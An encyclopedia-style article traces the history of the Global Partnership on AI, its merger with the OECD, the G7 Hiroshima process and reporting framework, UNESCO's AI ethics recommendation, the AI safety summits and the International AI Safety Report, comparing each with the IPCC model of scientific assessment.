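# The Global Partnership on AI and the Other International Bodies That Govern AI

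## The proposed International Panel on AI and how it became the Global Partnership

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body that brings governments and experts together to work on the responsible use of AI. Canada and France proposed it in 2018 as the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), and fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, hosts its secretariat, and in 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's own AI work. Other international efforts to govern AI include a process on advanced AI run by the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies; a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture; a series of summits that initially focused on AI safety; and a UN scientific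 panel on AI, in place since February 2026.

The task of scientific assessment links these bodies and is central to GPAI's early history. A scientific assessment is a periodic report that weighs existing research for governments and sets out where researchers agree, where they disagree and where evidence is missing. It leaves the choice of policy to others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this work for climate policy. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* describes the Canadian plan as an attempt to create an IPCC for AI, and Science|Business reported in June 2020 that the IPCC had been the model. The founders' own papers may not support these accounts.

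### How the IPCC works

The IPCC has 195 member governments by its own count, and any member state of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. Its governing principles define its role as assessing the scientific, technical and socio-economic information on human-induced climate change, its impacts and the options for responding (IPCC, 1998). Its reports are supposed to stay neutral on policy.

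Governments first agree on an outline, a schedule and a budget for an IPCC report. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the next steps. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau, which the member governments elect, chooses among them. The Bureau may also choose people whom nobody nominated, if it knows them from their publications (IPCC, 2024). The authors assess the literature and write a first draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments then review a second draft at the same time, and at the end the IPCC publishes all the comments with the authors' replies.

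The last step is unusual because government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it. The full report gets a lighter endorsement, "acceptance", without line-by-line talks. According to the IPCC (2024), the authors are in the room so that any change to the summary stays consistent with the full report. Line-by-line approval takes time, but a government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. The results then go into the negotiations under the UN climate convention, which the IPCC's principles commit it to support.

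Any body that might do the same for AI would have to settle who picks the experts, whether governments approve the text, what the assessment covers, which states are members, and which political meeting receives the result.

### What Canada and France proposed

Canada and France made their first proposal on the eve of the June 2018 G7 summit. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) called for an "international study group" with government experts at its core, joined by specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group would work independently and analyse the "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" needed to understand AI and its consequences. This wording closely resembles the IPCC's description of its own role. A task force would work out the details by the end of the year and share them with the G7.

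By December the study group had become the International Panel on AI, and its job had grown. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members". It would also set up working groups, follow what other organisations were doing, look for gaps, and convene and help coordinate international initiatives. Its analysis was meant to guide policy on AI and its "responsible adoption". The mandate set out six perspectives: science and technology, economic change, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity. It also gave eight sample themes, from data privacy to the future of work.

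The proposed panel differed greatly from the IPCC. It would have produced reports on request rather than periodically, so members could have avoided an awkward report by not asking for it. The IPCC covers many subjects, including economics, but they all concern one problem, whereas a panel on AI and everything it affects would have had to choose new questions each time. A mission of supporting AI adoption is also a policy position, even if a mild one.

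Two drafts from May 2019 gave more detail. The organisational fact sheet, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), put an annual high-level meeting at the top. Below it were a steering committee, with seats for states, industry, scientists and civil society, and an "independent Secretariat". The French government's copy of the sheet, also titled *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, omits the word "independent". A plenary of experts would meet annually to produce a report. Participating countries would commit to "consider and advance" the panel's observations and conclusions.

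The second draft, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, listed ten values that participants had to commit to, including democratic institutions, the free market and a free press. This excluded states that could not accept those values from IPAI, whereas any UN member can join the IPCC.

The yearly expert report is the part of this design closest to a scientific assessment, but the drafts contain no procedure for choosing the experts and no round of government review. They let the panel "adopt" reports but don't define the word, which in the IPCC means that governments go through a text section by section. The plan was more ambitious than the IPCC in one respect, because IPAI's participants would have promised to advance its conclusions, while governments in the IPCC endorse findings without promising to act on them. Neither the 2018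 papers nor the 2019 drafts mention the IPCC.

### The American objection

When Canada and France presented the drafts, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had shown interest. The United States was the only G7 country that had not. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists the interested parties and gives the plan to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August.

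At Biarritz the leaders only "acknowledged" the proposal and did not launch the body, according to the timeline attached to the founders' launch statement, which the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore published as *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The timeline already uses the name Global Partnership for that stage. In October 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that the OECD would host the secretariat and that two centres of expertise, in Paris and Montreal, would support the work.

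Washington mainly feared regulation. The Trump administration argued that too much focus on it would hold back American innovation, as the Associated Press reported in *US Joins International AI Panel*. Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reports a second worry, that the new group might conflict with the OECD's framework. Forty-two countries had adopted the OECD's AI principles in May 2019.

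The United States reversed its position and joined the Global Partnership at the end of May 2020, while it held the G7 presidency. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope had led the country to join. He said American officials had worked hard to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

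Concern about China was the other half of the explanation. Kratsios accused Beijing of "twisting technology" against civil liberties and said that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the UN. Speaking to Bloomberg, he compared the partnership with American efforts to contain Chinese influence over 5G networks. An op-ed the administration placed in the Wall Street Journal, partly preserved as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), also cited reports that China was using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic.

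The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a body that had just promised not to write standards was poorly suited to preventing China from writing them. The China argument makes more sense as a reason to want a group of like-minded states, and it clearly affected membership. A climate-style panel, open to every UN member, would have had to admit China.

### The partnership at its launch

The fifteen founders were the seven G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, New Zealand, India, South Korea, Singapore, Mexico and Slovenia. They set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and also asked the experts to work urgently on using AI against COVID-19. The Montreal centre looked after the first two groups, and the Paris centre, run by the French computer science institute Inria, looked after the other two.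 Canada promised up to C$15 million over five years. Science|Business noted that the other founders had not yet said what they would pay.

A council of ministers or their deputies had final authority. A steering committee of five government representatives and six people from outside government turned the council's direction into work plans. All the experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which met at least once a year. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put the group's size at 100 to 150 people, each expected to volunteer six to eight hours a month, which is enough time to steer a project but very little for reading and weighing a fast-moving research literature.

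Governments strongly influenced the choice of these people. The founders designated the first members of the working groups, except for some whom UNESCO recommended. From 2021, experts could nominate themselves, and GPAI admitted fifteen of them that year. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which revised the founding rules, the steering committee recommends experts and government representatives appoint them all, but the experts serve as individuals and need not come from member countries.

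### What GPAI asked of its experts, and what they wrote

On paper, GPAI did have an assessment function. Its 2022 terms commit it to assess information "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", a formula taken almost word for word from the climate panel, the IPCC. The same sentence ends with options for "adaptation and mitigation", which are climate policy terms that fit AI rather badly. The formula had already appeared in GPAI's questions and answers of November 2021.

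The terms also require the experts to produce an annual report assessing "key AI developments and trends". The report was mainly a synthesis of the working groups' activities that year rather than a periodic scientific assessment. The groups worked on applied projects, which the member governments approved in advance. Ministers would "welcome and discuss" the report but not approve its text, so the experts kept their freedom and no minister had to agree with what they wrote.

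One of GPAI's first outputs, the *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), came from a group of 30 experts, including people from OpenAI, DeepMind and IBM. Its co-chairs were the roboticist Raja Chatila and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later led the International AI Safety Report. By then the group had existed for less than six months and had met five times. It decided to look for gaps in what others were already doing, invited bids for a study and hired The Future Society, a policy organisation. The Future Society delivered the study a little over seven weeks after its first meeting with the group's steering committee.

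The study presented 30 promising initiatives in responsible AI and judged them on criteria such as their fit with the OECD's principles and how well they might spread to other countries. Governments would have found little in it about how capable AI systems were or how strong the evidence for a given risk was. The group then planned committees on drug discovery, climate change, education, social media and governance. The drug discovery committee, for instance, might work out licensing rules that favoured poor countries.

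The other three groups also leaned toward practical work. Data governance experts were to "collate evidence" but also to undertake applied projects, according to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020). The future of work group studied real cases of AI in workplaces, according to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020), and GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020) dealt with practical tools for turning research into products. Some of this work was probably useful, but none of it amounted to a regular account of the state of the science. GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020), a set of slides from that November, described the partnership as "project-oriented".

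### Did American pressure remove the IPCC function?

The evidence partly supports the account that Canada and France designed an IPCC for AI and the United States removed the features that made it resemble the IPCC. Kratsios said openly that changes of scope had brought the United States in, and the rules did change in the direction that American officials wanted. The 2022 terms drop the promise to "advance" the panel's conclusions and instead keep GPAI focused on applying existing principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", which restates Kratsios's assurance. The secretariat went to the OECD, the organisation whose framework the Americans had wanted to protect. No public record shows that they asked for this, but the timing is consistent with such a request.

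The weak part of this account is its assumption that the original plan had an IPCC function to remove. The December 2018 mandate already included reports on request, a scope without clear limits and a long list of other duties, and Canada and France never proposed that governments approve a text. The negotiations Kratsios described took place in the year before May 2020, when the mandate had already been public for months. American officials may have privately pressed Canada and France earlier, but neither the Associated Press nor Bloomberg reports this.

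The United States objected because it feared rules and standards, and the IPCC makes neither. A panel that only assessed research and stayed neutral on policy would have met that objection better than the one in the drafts, with its promise to act on conclusions. The clearest borrowing from the IPCC, the wording about comprehensive and objective assessment, appears in the rules of the Global Partnership, which the United States joined, but not in the 2018 mandate or the 2019 drafts.

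The balance of the work did shift between 2019 and the launch, from analysis and reports towards applied projects. Possible reasons include American pressure, the founders' wish to show quick results in a pandemic, and the fact that a volunteer with a day a month can finish a project more easily than an assessment. The surviving papers do not establish the cause, and the 2022 terms are weak evidence of what the founders agreed in 2020 because they are a revision. The papers do show that GPAI had a mandate to assess the science but spent its experts' time on other things.

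## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process, UNESCO and the merger with the OECD

When the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, ChatGPT was about six months old, and governments wanted to know what generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content) would mean for them. Explaining that was close to the job Canada and France had once imagined for their panel. In their communiqué, the G7 leaders instead encouraged GPAI "to conduct practical projects", and organisations "such as the OECD" to consider analysing the impact of policy developments.

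GPAI had already drifted into that division of labour, and its most powerful members had now put it in writing. The leaders also told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI Process, to discuss generative AI by the end of the year in cooperation with both bodies. They suggested topics such as copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation.

### What the process produced, and GPAI's part in it

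The OECD secretariat wrote the first product, a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, in July and August 2023. According to the G7 digital ministers' statement of September 2023, the report took stock of priorities that the leaders had already highlighted, with input from the G7 working group. Members' main concerns included disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, security and safety. The report was the closest the process came to a scientific assessment, but it was a one-off, written quickly, and it started from the concerns of a few governments.

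Eleven guiding principles and an eleven-point code of conduct followed on 30 October, both for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under both, developers should look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their systems against theft and attack, and label AI-generated content where that is technically feasible. The code is voluntary; the G7 leaders only "call on" developers to commit to it. In December the ministers extended the eleven principles to everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, as far as each applies, and added a twelfth on responsible use.

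GPAI took part in the ministers' meetings as a partner, but the G7 digital ministers' statement of December 2023 credits only the OECD's report as an input to the principles and the code. It mentions GPAI under "project-based cooperation". One of the projects was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, in which GPAI, the OECD, UNESCO and others planned to test ways to counter disinformation.

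The other main project came from Japan, which proposed a third GPAI support centre, alongside Montreal and Paris, to research how to put the principles and the code into practice. GPAI's ministers approved the plan in December 2023, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Overview of GPAI*, and the centre was officially established in July 2024. Its main task was the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project. After an open call to about 400 experts, 18 joined. They worked on the technical safety of large language models, the data behind those models, and artificial general intelligence, according to the center's *SAFE Project*. The work ended in December 2024 and produced two reports and a searchable database of risks and possible remedies.

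By then the code was more than a year old. GPAI's projects grew out of the Hiroshima process, and there is no sign that any of them contributed to its texts.

### Companies report on themselves

A voluntary code has little force if nobody can see who follows it. The G7 therefore asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring the code, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a public questionnaire. Its seven sections cover:

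- how a company identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and secures its systems
- what it publishes about its systems
- who is responsible inside the company and what happens after an incident
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it pays for
- what it does for wider human interests

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete if the information is already at hand. That is not much time for a large developer to describe all of its safety work.

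The OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations, in April 2025, and 25 organisations reported that year. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed early reports from 20 organisations for the OECD, although later OECD pages give the number as 25.

The bigger technology firms had more advanced methods and paid more attention to risks to society. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but watermarks and similar technical labels were rare outside some large firms. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the findings, acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare because participants ranged from leading developers to small teams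 working on regional language models.

Participants also objected strongly to any ranking, which they said could penalise honesty. They have a point, since a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it, but the lack of a ranking also benefits the companies with the weakest practices.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each answers only the questions relevant to its role. It also adds questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and combines tick-boxes with free text to make the answers easier to compare. The main aim was to attract smaller companies. The OECD's launch notice lists more than 50 organisations that had promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google,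 which both reported in the first round, are not on the list.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* records that 31 reports arrived between June and September. The OECD had set 1 September as the cut-off for its next full analysis but has since moved it to 15 January 2027.

The early results on agents are the most informative so far. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific ways of identifying the risks. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, only eight describe looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. That is a low number, because much of the danger from an agent depends on what it can reach. Some organisations may do more than they report.

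Outside opinion is divided. Brookings considers the framework a potentially important advance because companies can learn from one another and business customers can compare suppliers. *Bridging frameworks* (2026), an article by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter on the OECD's site, points to a practical attraction for firms that already comply with EU law. It reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80% of the new questions touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly.

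*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's 100 largest companies disclose about AI risk, finds a more basic fault in Version 2.0, which has no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole risk management process without naming a single risk. This is a serious objection to a tool meant for comparison, and more tick-boxes won't fix it. The reports are useful raw material for a government that wants to know how dangerous a class of AI systems is, but someone would still have to test the companies' statements against independent research.

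The OECD secretariat runs the framework and publishes the analyses. The framework is also a GPAI project, because since mid-2024 the secretariat has served GPAI and the OECD's own AI work as one programme. An undated summary of a GPAI ministerial meeting, published by the OECD, lists the framework among GPAI's key projects.

### Why the two bodies merged

The merger began when an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD, under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat, ran out in December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a replacement during 2023 but failed. GPAI's concept note of June 2024, the founding document of the merged body, does not give the reason. Members then extended the hosting by six months, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to find a lasting arrangement.

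A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May. It proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the joint body on 7 March. It approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to respond in writing, with silence counting as consent. The hosting arrangement then had two days left. India, which chaired GPAI that year, announced the result at a summit in New Delhi in early July.

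The integrated partnership brought together all 44 OECD and GPAI member countries on what the note calls an "equal footing". This mattered most to the six that were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. They have the same rights as other members in discussions, decisions and the admission of new members, and the note promised that their nationals would be able to apply for jobs in the secretariat. Decisions require consensus, which in practice gives each member a veto.

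The merger also changed how the partnership is funded. OECD members already pay for the organisation's AI programme through its core budget, so the note proposed a fee only for countries outside the OECD, initially EUR 20,000 a year. Contributions to the old GPAI secretariat had been EUR 54,000. The partnership has eight members outside the OECD today, so the fee would raise EUR 160,000 a year if all of them paid, and the secretariat depends almost entirely on the OECD's budget. The partnership approves its own budget, which then becomes part of the OECD's overall budget. Countries outside the OECD have no vote on the overall budget, so they are probably not on an equal footing with OECD members at that stage.

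### Who approves a GPAI report

The integrated partnership has three governing bodies. The Plenary, which includes all members, meets at least twice a year and makes most of the decisions. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's meetings but cannot make decisions. The Council, where ministers meet, gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's work. It last met in New Delhi in February 2026. Business, trade unions, civil society and the heads of the expert groups can speak in the Plenary but have no part in its decisions.

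The most important rule for scientific independence is that a report may carry the GPAI name only if the Plenary approves it. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments. It then writes the full document "in consultation with the expert community" and brings it back for approval.

Under the earlier arrangement, the experts' annual report did not need ministers' approval. Now officials do the writing and governments must consent. Members also nominate the experts, and the secretariat can invite others for balance. The note does not mention self-nomination, which GPAI had allowed since 2021.

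The IPCC also needs government approval, and few people would call its reports worthless for that reason. But governments negotiate only the summary of an IPCC report, and they do so with its authors present. The concept note gives GPAI's experts no such protection. One unhappy government in the Plenary could hold up an entire GPAI report, and outsiders might never learn which sentence it objected to.

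Experts can bypass the Plenary by publishing work outside the official programme under an "affiliated" brand, with a separate logo. The secretariat tells members about the proposal, and they have three weeks to comment on it and on the use of the brand. Their comments concern the plan, not the finished text, and the note gives them no explicit veto. This route gives experts freedom but no money from the partnership's budget. The most likely sponsors are the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, which their own governments fund. Experts could publish an independent assessment of AI this way, but they would need a sponsor and could not claim to speak for GPAI.

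The SAFE project's experts finished their work at the end of 2024, and the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center presented a summary in Paris in February 2025. The reports then went through the OECD and GPAI approval processes and were published in September, according to the centre's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025). Seven months is a long delay for a survey of AI safety, since the models it describes may be out of date by the time it is published.

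### Was GPAI absorbed?

The OECD largely absorbed GPAI as an organisation. The integrated partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure, is funded from its budget and publishes on its website. The merger also combined GPAI's group of experts with the OECD's own network. The Tokyo centre describes SAFE, which began as a GPAI project, as a project "directly under the OECD". In the Belgrade declaration of December 2024, five months after the merger, GPAI's ministers confirmed that the body's official name was GPAI "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

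The members still had good reasons to merge. GPAI and the OECD had been running separate secretariats and expert networks on much the same subjects, and countries that belonged to both were paying twice. GPAI's existence also depended on a hosting agreement that its members had just failed to renew. Under the OECD's financial rules, they no longer need such an agreement to fund the secretariat. In its July 2024 announcement, the OECD also stressed the link between policy and research and the prospect of more members from developing countries. India and Brazil gained an equal voice in AI work that OECD members had previously controlled.

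The members could have kept GPAI separate with a secretariat outside the OECD, but they would have had to find it a new home and pay for it themselves, and they rejected that option. Science probably did not lose much from the merger, since GPAI was not producing regular assessments before 2024. The merger did make such assessments harder to start, because an expert group would now need every member's consent to write one under the GPAI name.

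### Members and shared values

By 2026 GPAI had 46 member countries and the European Union. Two of the countries, Malta and Saudi Arabia, have joined since the merger. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets three conditions for joining, besides the fee. A country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI and the values in it, show an active role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate competent experts. Existing members then decide by consensus.

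In the Belgrade declaration, GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights as their shared core values. Malta, a democracy and EU member, easily fits those values. It is hard to see how Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy without an elected national legislature, fits them, but no member blocked its entry.

The condition can be read as concerning a country's commitments on AI rather than its form of government, since the formal test is adherence to an OECD text. But this reading falls well short of the democratic values that the 2019 draft declaration required, and it weakens the American argument of 2020 for a group of like-minded states. With Saudi Arabia as a member, those values no longer explain China's exclusion. A simpler explanation is that China would need the consent of every member, including the United States.

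### UNESCO

UNESCO has a much broader membership. All 193 of its member states at the time, including China and Saudi Arabia, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The non-binding text asks states to protect human rights, keep humans responsible for decisions and make AI systems transparent, and it opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The fact that so many governments accepted those last two points suggests that adopting the text required little of them. UNESCO does follow up by collecting periodic reports from states and providing a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply the text.

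UNESCO is an observer in GPAI, so it can join the discussion but has no part in decisions. The 2024 concept note allowed it to keep that status. The practical links between the two are modest. UNESCO recommended some of GPAI's first experts, and they worked together on the Global Challenge.

GPAI and UNESCO overlap far more than they cooperate. The Belgrade declaration lists employment, data governance, environmental impact and gender among GPAI's topics, and UNESCO's Recommendation has chapters on all of them. Both texts share similar principles of human rights, transparency and accountability. A government that belongs to both bodies therefore has two sets of commitments on much the same subjects, and neither comes with a regular report on the science. UNESCO has since taken on a supporting role in the UN scientific panel, which is charged with producing one.

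The United States was not a UNESCO member when the Recommendation passed, having left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, but in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026. As of early December 2026, it is still a UNESCO member, and it remains on GPAI's list of members.

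## The AI safety summits and the International AI Safety Report

In June 2023, a month after the Hiroshima summit, the United Kingdom announced that it would hold its own international meeting on AI. It could already raise the subject in GPAI, where it was a founding member, and in the G7, the OECD and UNESCO. Chatham House noted in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) that some critics complained the plan added another process to a crowded field.

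### Why the British did not use GPAI

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a wartime codebreaking centre north of London. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. The organisers focused on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They worried about misuse, such as in biological or cyber attacks, and about people losing control of advanced systems.

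The UK government's official guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), comes closest to giving a reason for a new forum. It leaves misinformation, bias and mass automation to "existing international processes" and presents the summit as a complement to the work of GPAI, the OECD and others. That explains why the British did not take up bias at Bletchley, but not why they could not have taken frontier risks to GPAI, whose Tokyo centre had experts studying the safety of large language models a year later. British officials never said in the summit papers that GPAI was unsuitable.

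The agreed texts acknowledge older international bodies. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union resolved to address frontier risks "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", including further summits. The declaration does not name GPAI, but the host's own account, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), commends it for "applied research and practical activities". This was a fair description of GPAI's role by then, and it left the assessment of frontier AI to others.

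A better explanation, from the same summary, is that many participants agreed that frontier risks required them to "look beyond traditional groupings" and cooperate with countries whose views and interests differed from theirs. China, the obvious example, joined the declaration, as did eight other countries that belonged to neither GPAI nor the OECD: Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The United States had joined GPAI partly to counter Chinese influence, so bringing China into GPAI within five months was never realistic.

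Seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published their safety policies just before the summit. On the second day, the participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. People from OpenAI and DeepMind had worked in GPAI's expert groups, but as individual volunteers who could not make promises for their employers.

GPAI's troubles may also have contributed, although no British document mentions them. Its hosting agreement was about to expire, so the British government, which was in a hurry, had little reason to give it a new task.

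### GPAI and the later summits

South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, France followed in Paris in February 2025, and India in New Delhi in February 2026. When GPAI's ministers announced the merger with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, their New Delhi declaration (GPAI, 2024) listed Bletchley, Seoul and the coming Paris meeting among the initiatives with which GPAI should promote "synergies". The ministers also recalled their earlier description of GPAI as a "nodal initiative" in global cooperation on AI. By then, much of that cooperation was taking place at meetings that GPAI had not organised.

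After Seoul, the summits covered a wider range of subjects. France called its summit the AI Action Summit, and its declaration called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. The United States refused to sign. India's AI Impact Summit had three guiding themes, "People, Planet and Progress", according to the OECD's page *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory's activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In 2023 the British had described a division of labour in which the summits dealt with frontier dangers and older bodies dealt with everything else. That division had largely disappeared, and the summits now covered much the same ground as GPAI, with a wider group of countries.

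GPAI's Council met on the margins of the India summit on 20 February 2026, with ministers from Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. In the statement that GPAI (2026) issued afterwards, there are few decisions in any strict sense. The ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members and named the projects they cared about most:

- better tracking of national AI policies, with live data on computing capacity and investment
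- wider use of the Hiroshima reporting framework
- further analysis of new developments such as AI agents
- a larger catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which would also feed into the summit's own "Trusted AI Commons"
- a policy toolkit, to be written together with countries outside GPAI
- studies of AI in agriculture and other sectors

Some items on the list could be used in a scientific assessment, but none of them is a scientific assessment itself. The co-chairs did not mention the International AI Safety Report, although its second edition had come out 17 days earlier to inform the same summit.

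### How the report is made

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and the United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK government set out the report's mandate in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The report was to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models and identify research priorities, but make no policy recommendations. The UK government expected it to complement the work of GPAI, the OECD and the UN.

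Bengio was again doing something like the work that Canada and France had once imagined for their panel. As co-chair of GPAI's group on responsible AI in 2020, he had relied on volunteers and outside consultants. He now had a government secretariat, a defined subject and the right to choose his writers.

The February 2024 rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave Bengio the final say on each report's scope, writers and wording. Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which would meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. If panel members disagreed, Bengio and the secretariat would look for consensus, and Bengio would decide if they found none. A member who still objected to the near-final text could have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

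Those rules applied to the first report. The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and gives the writing team "full discretion" over the content. A government can comment on anything through its nominee but cannot remove any of the text.

Many of the nominees are officials, so governments can make their views known even though nobody votes. The UK government's July 2025 membership list, *International AI Safety Report*, includes Canada's chief science adviser, France's national AI coordinator and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, alongside professors from Brazil, China and India.

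More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but governments chose only a minority of them. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named one member of the panel. The other contributors were mainly writers, specialist reviewers and senior advisers. A writing team of over 30 people, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers, sent early drafts to outside specialists. The panel, the senior advisers and reviewers from civil society and industry then read a consolidated draft.

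The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. It is sensible to have these companies check facts, but the writers should be open about what the companies asked for. The IPCC publishes review comments and its authors' replies, but the 2024 rules do not require the report's writers to do so.

GPAI has no seat on the panel. Its nearest connection is the OECD, which has its own nominee. The International AI Safety Report also uses research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for its scenarios of AI in 2030.

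### Editions and updates

Bengio's team published an interim report on 17 May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. They published the first full edition on 29 January 2025 and presented it at the Paris summit the next month. It covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. The risks included bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and environmental damage.

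A yearly report soon proved too slow. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that significant changes can occur within months and sometimes weeks. That update, released on 15 October 2025, covered new training techniques that let AI systems reason step by step and work alone for longer, and their implications for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight. The second, released on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair, gives both dates.

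The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It is narrower than the first and deals only with "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. There are eight:

- criminal use of AI-generated content
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
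- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on jobs
- effects on human autonomy

Bengio and colleagues organise the International AI Safety Report around what they call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence can also be short-lived. The report found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, but the half-hour estimate is already out of date.

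### Compared with the IPCC and the 2018 plan

The British government said in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* that the IPCC's practice had inspired the rules, and Bengio names the same model in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The two bodies have a similar task, which is to assess existing research at intervals and state where experts disagree, while staying out of policy.

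The institutions are much less alike. One government appointed Bengio, and he selects the writers himself, whereas an elected Bureau selects the IPCC's. Governments do not approve any part of his report, not even a summary. The countries on his panel are essentially those that the United Kingdom invited to Bletchley. The IPCC's findings inform treaty negotiations, but his go to a summit that has a new host each time and no duty to respond.

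Bengio's report fills the IPCC's role for AI better than the panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018 would have, mostly because it requires much less of governments. They don't have to request the report or promise to act on its findings, and it covers only one class of technology. China and Saudi Arabia have nominees on its advisory panel, although the democratic values in the 2019 drafts of the Canadian and French plan would probably have kept both countries out of the earlier body.

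### Objections to the report

The narrow scope has drawn criticism since before Bletchley. Chatham House reported that sceptics thought warnings about frontier AI were vague about how harm would occur and drew attention away from jobs and discrimination. Bengio replies in the 2026 foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, including that of the UN scientific panel. The 2026 report still covers jobs, but it dropped bias, privacy and copyright in the same month that the UN appointed its panel, which had not yet published anything. Bengio's second argument therefore depends on how well the panel covers those subjects.

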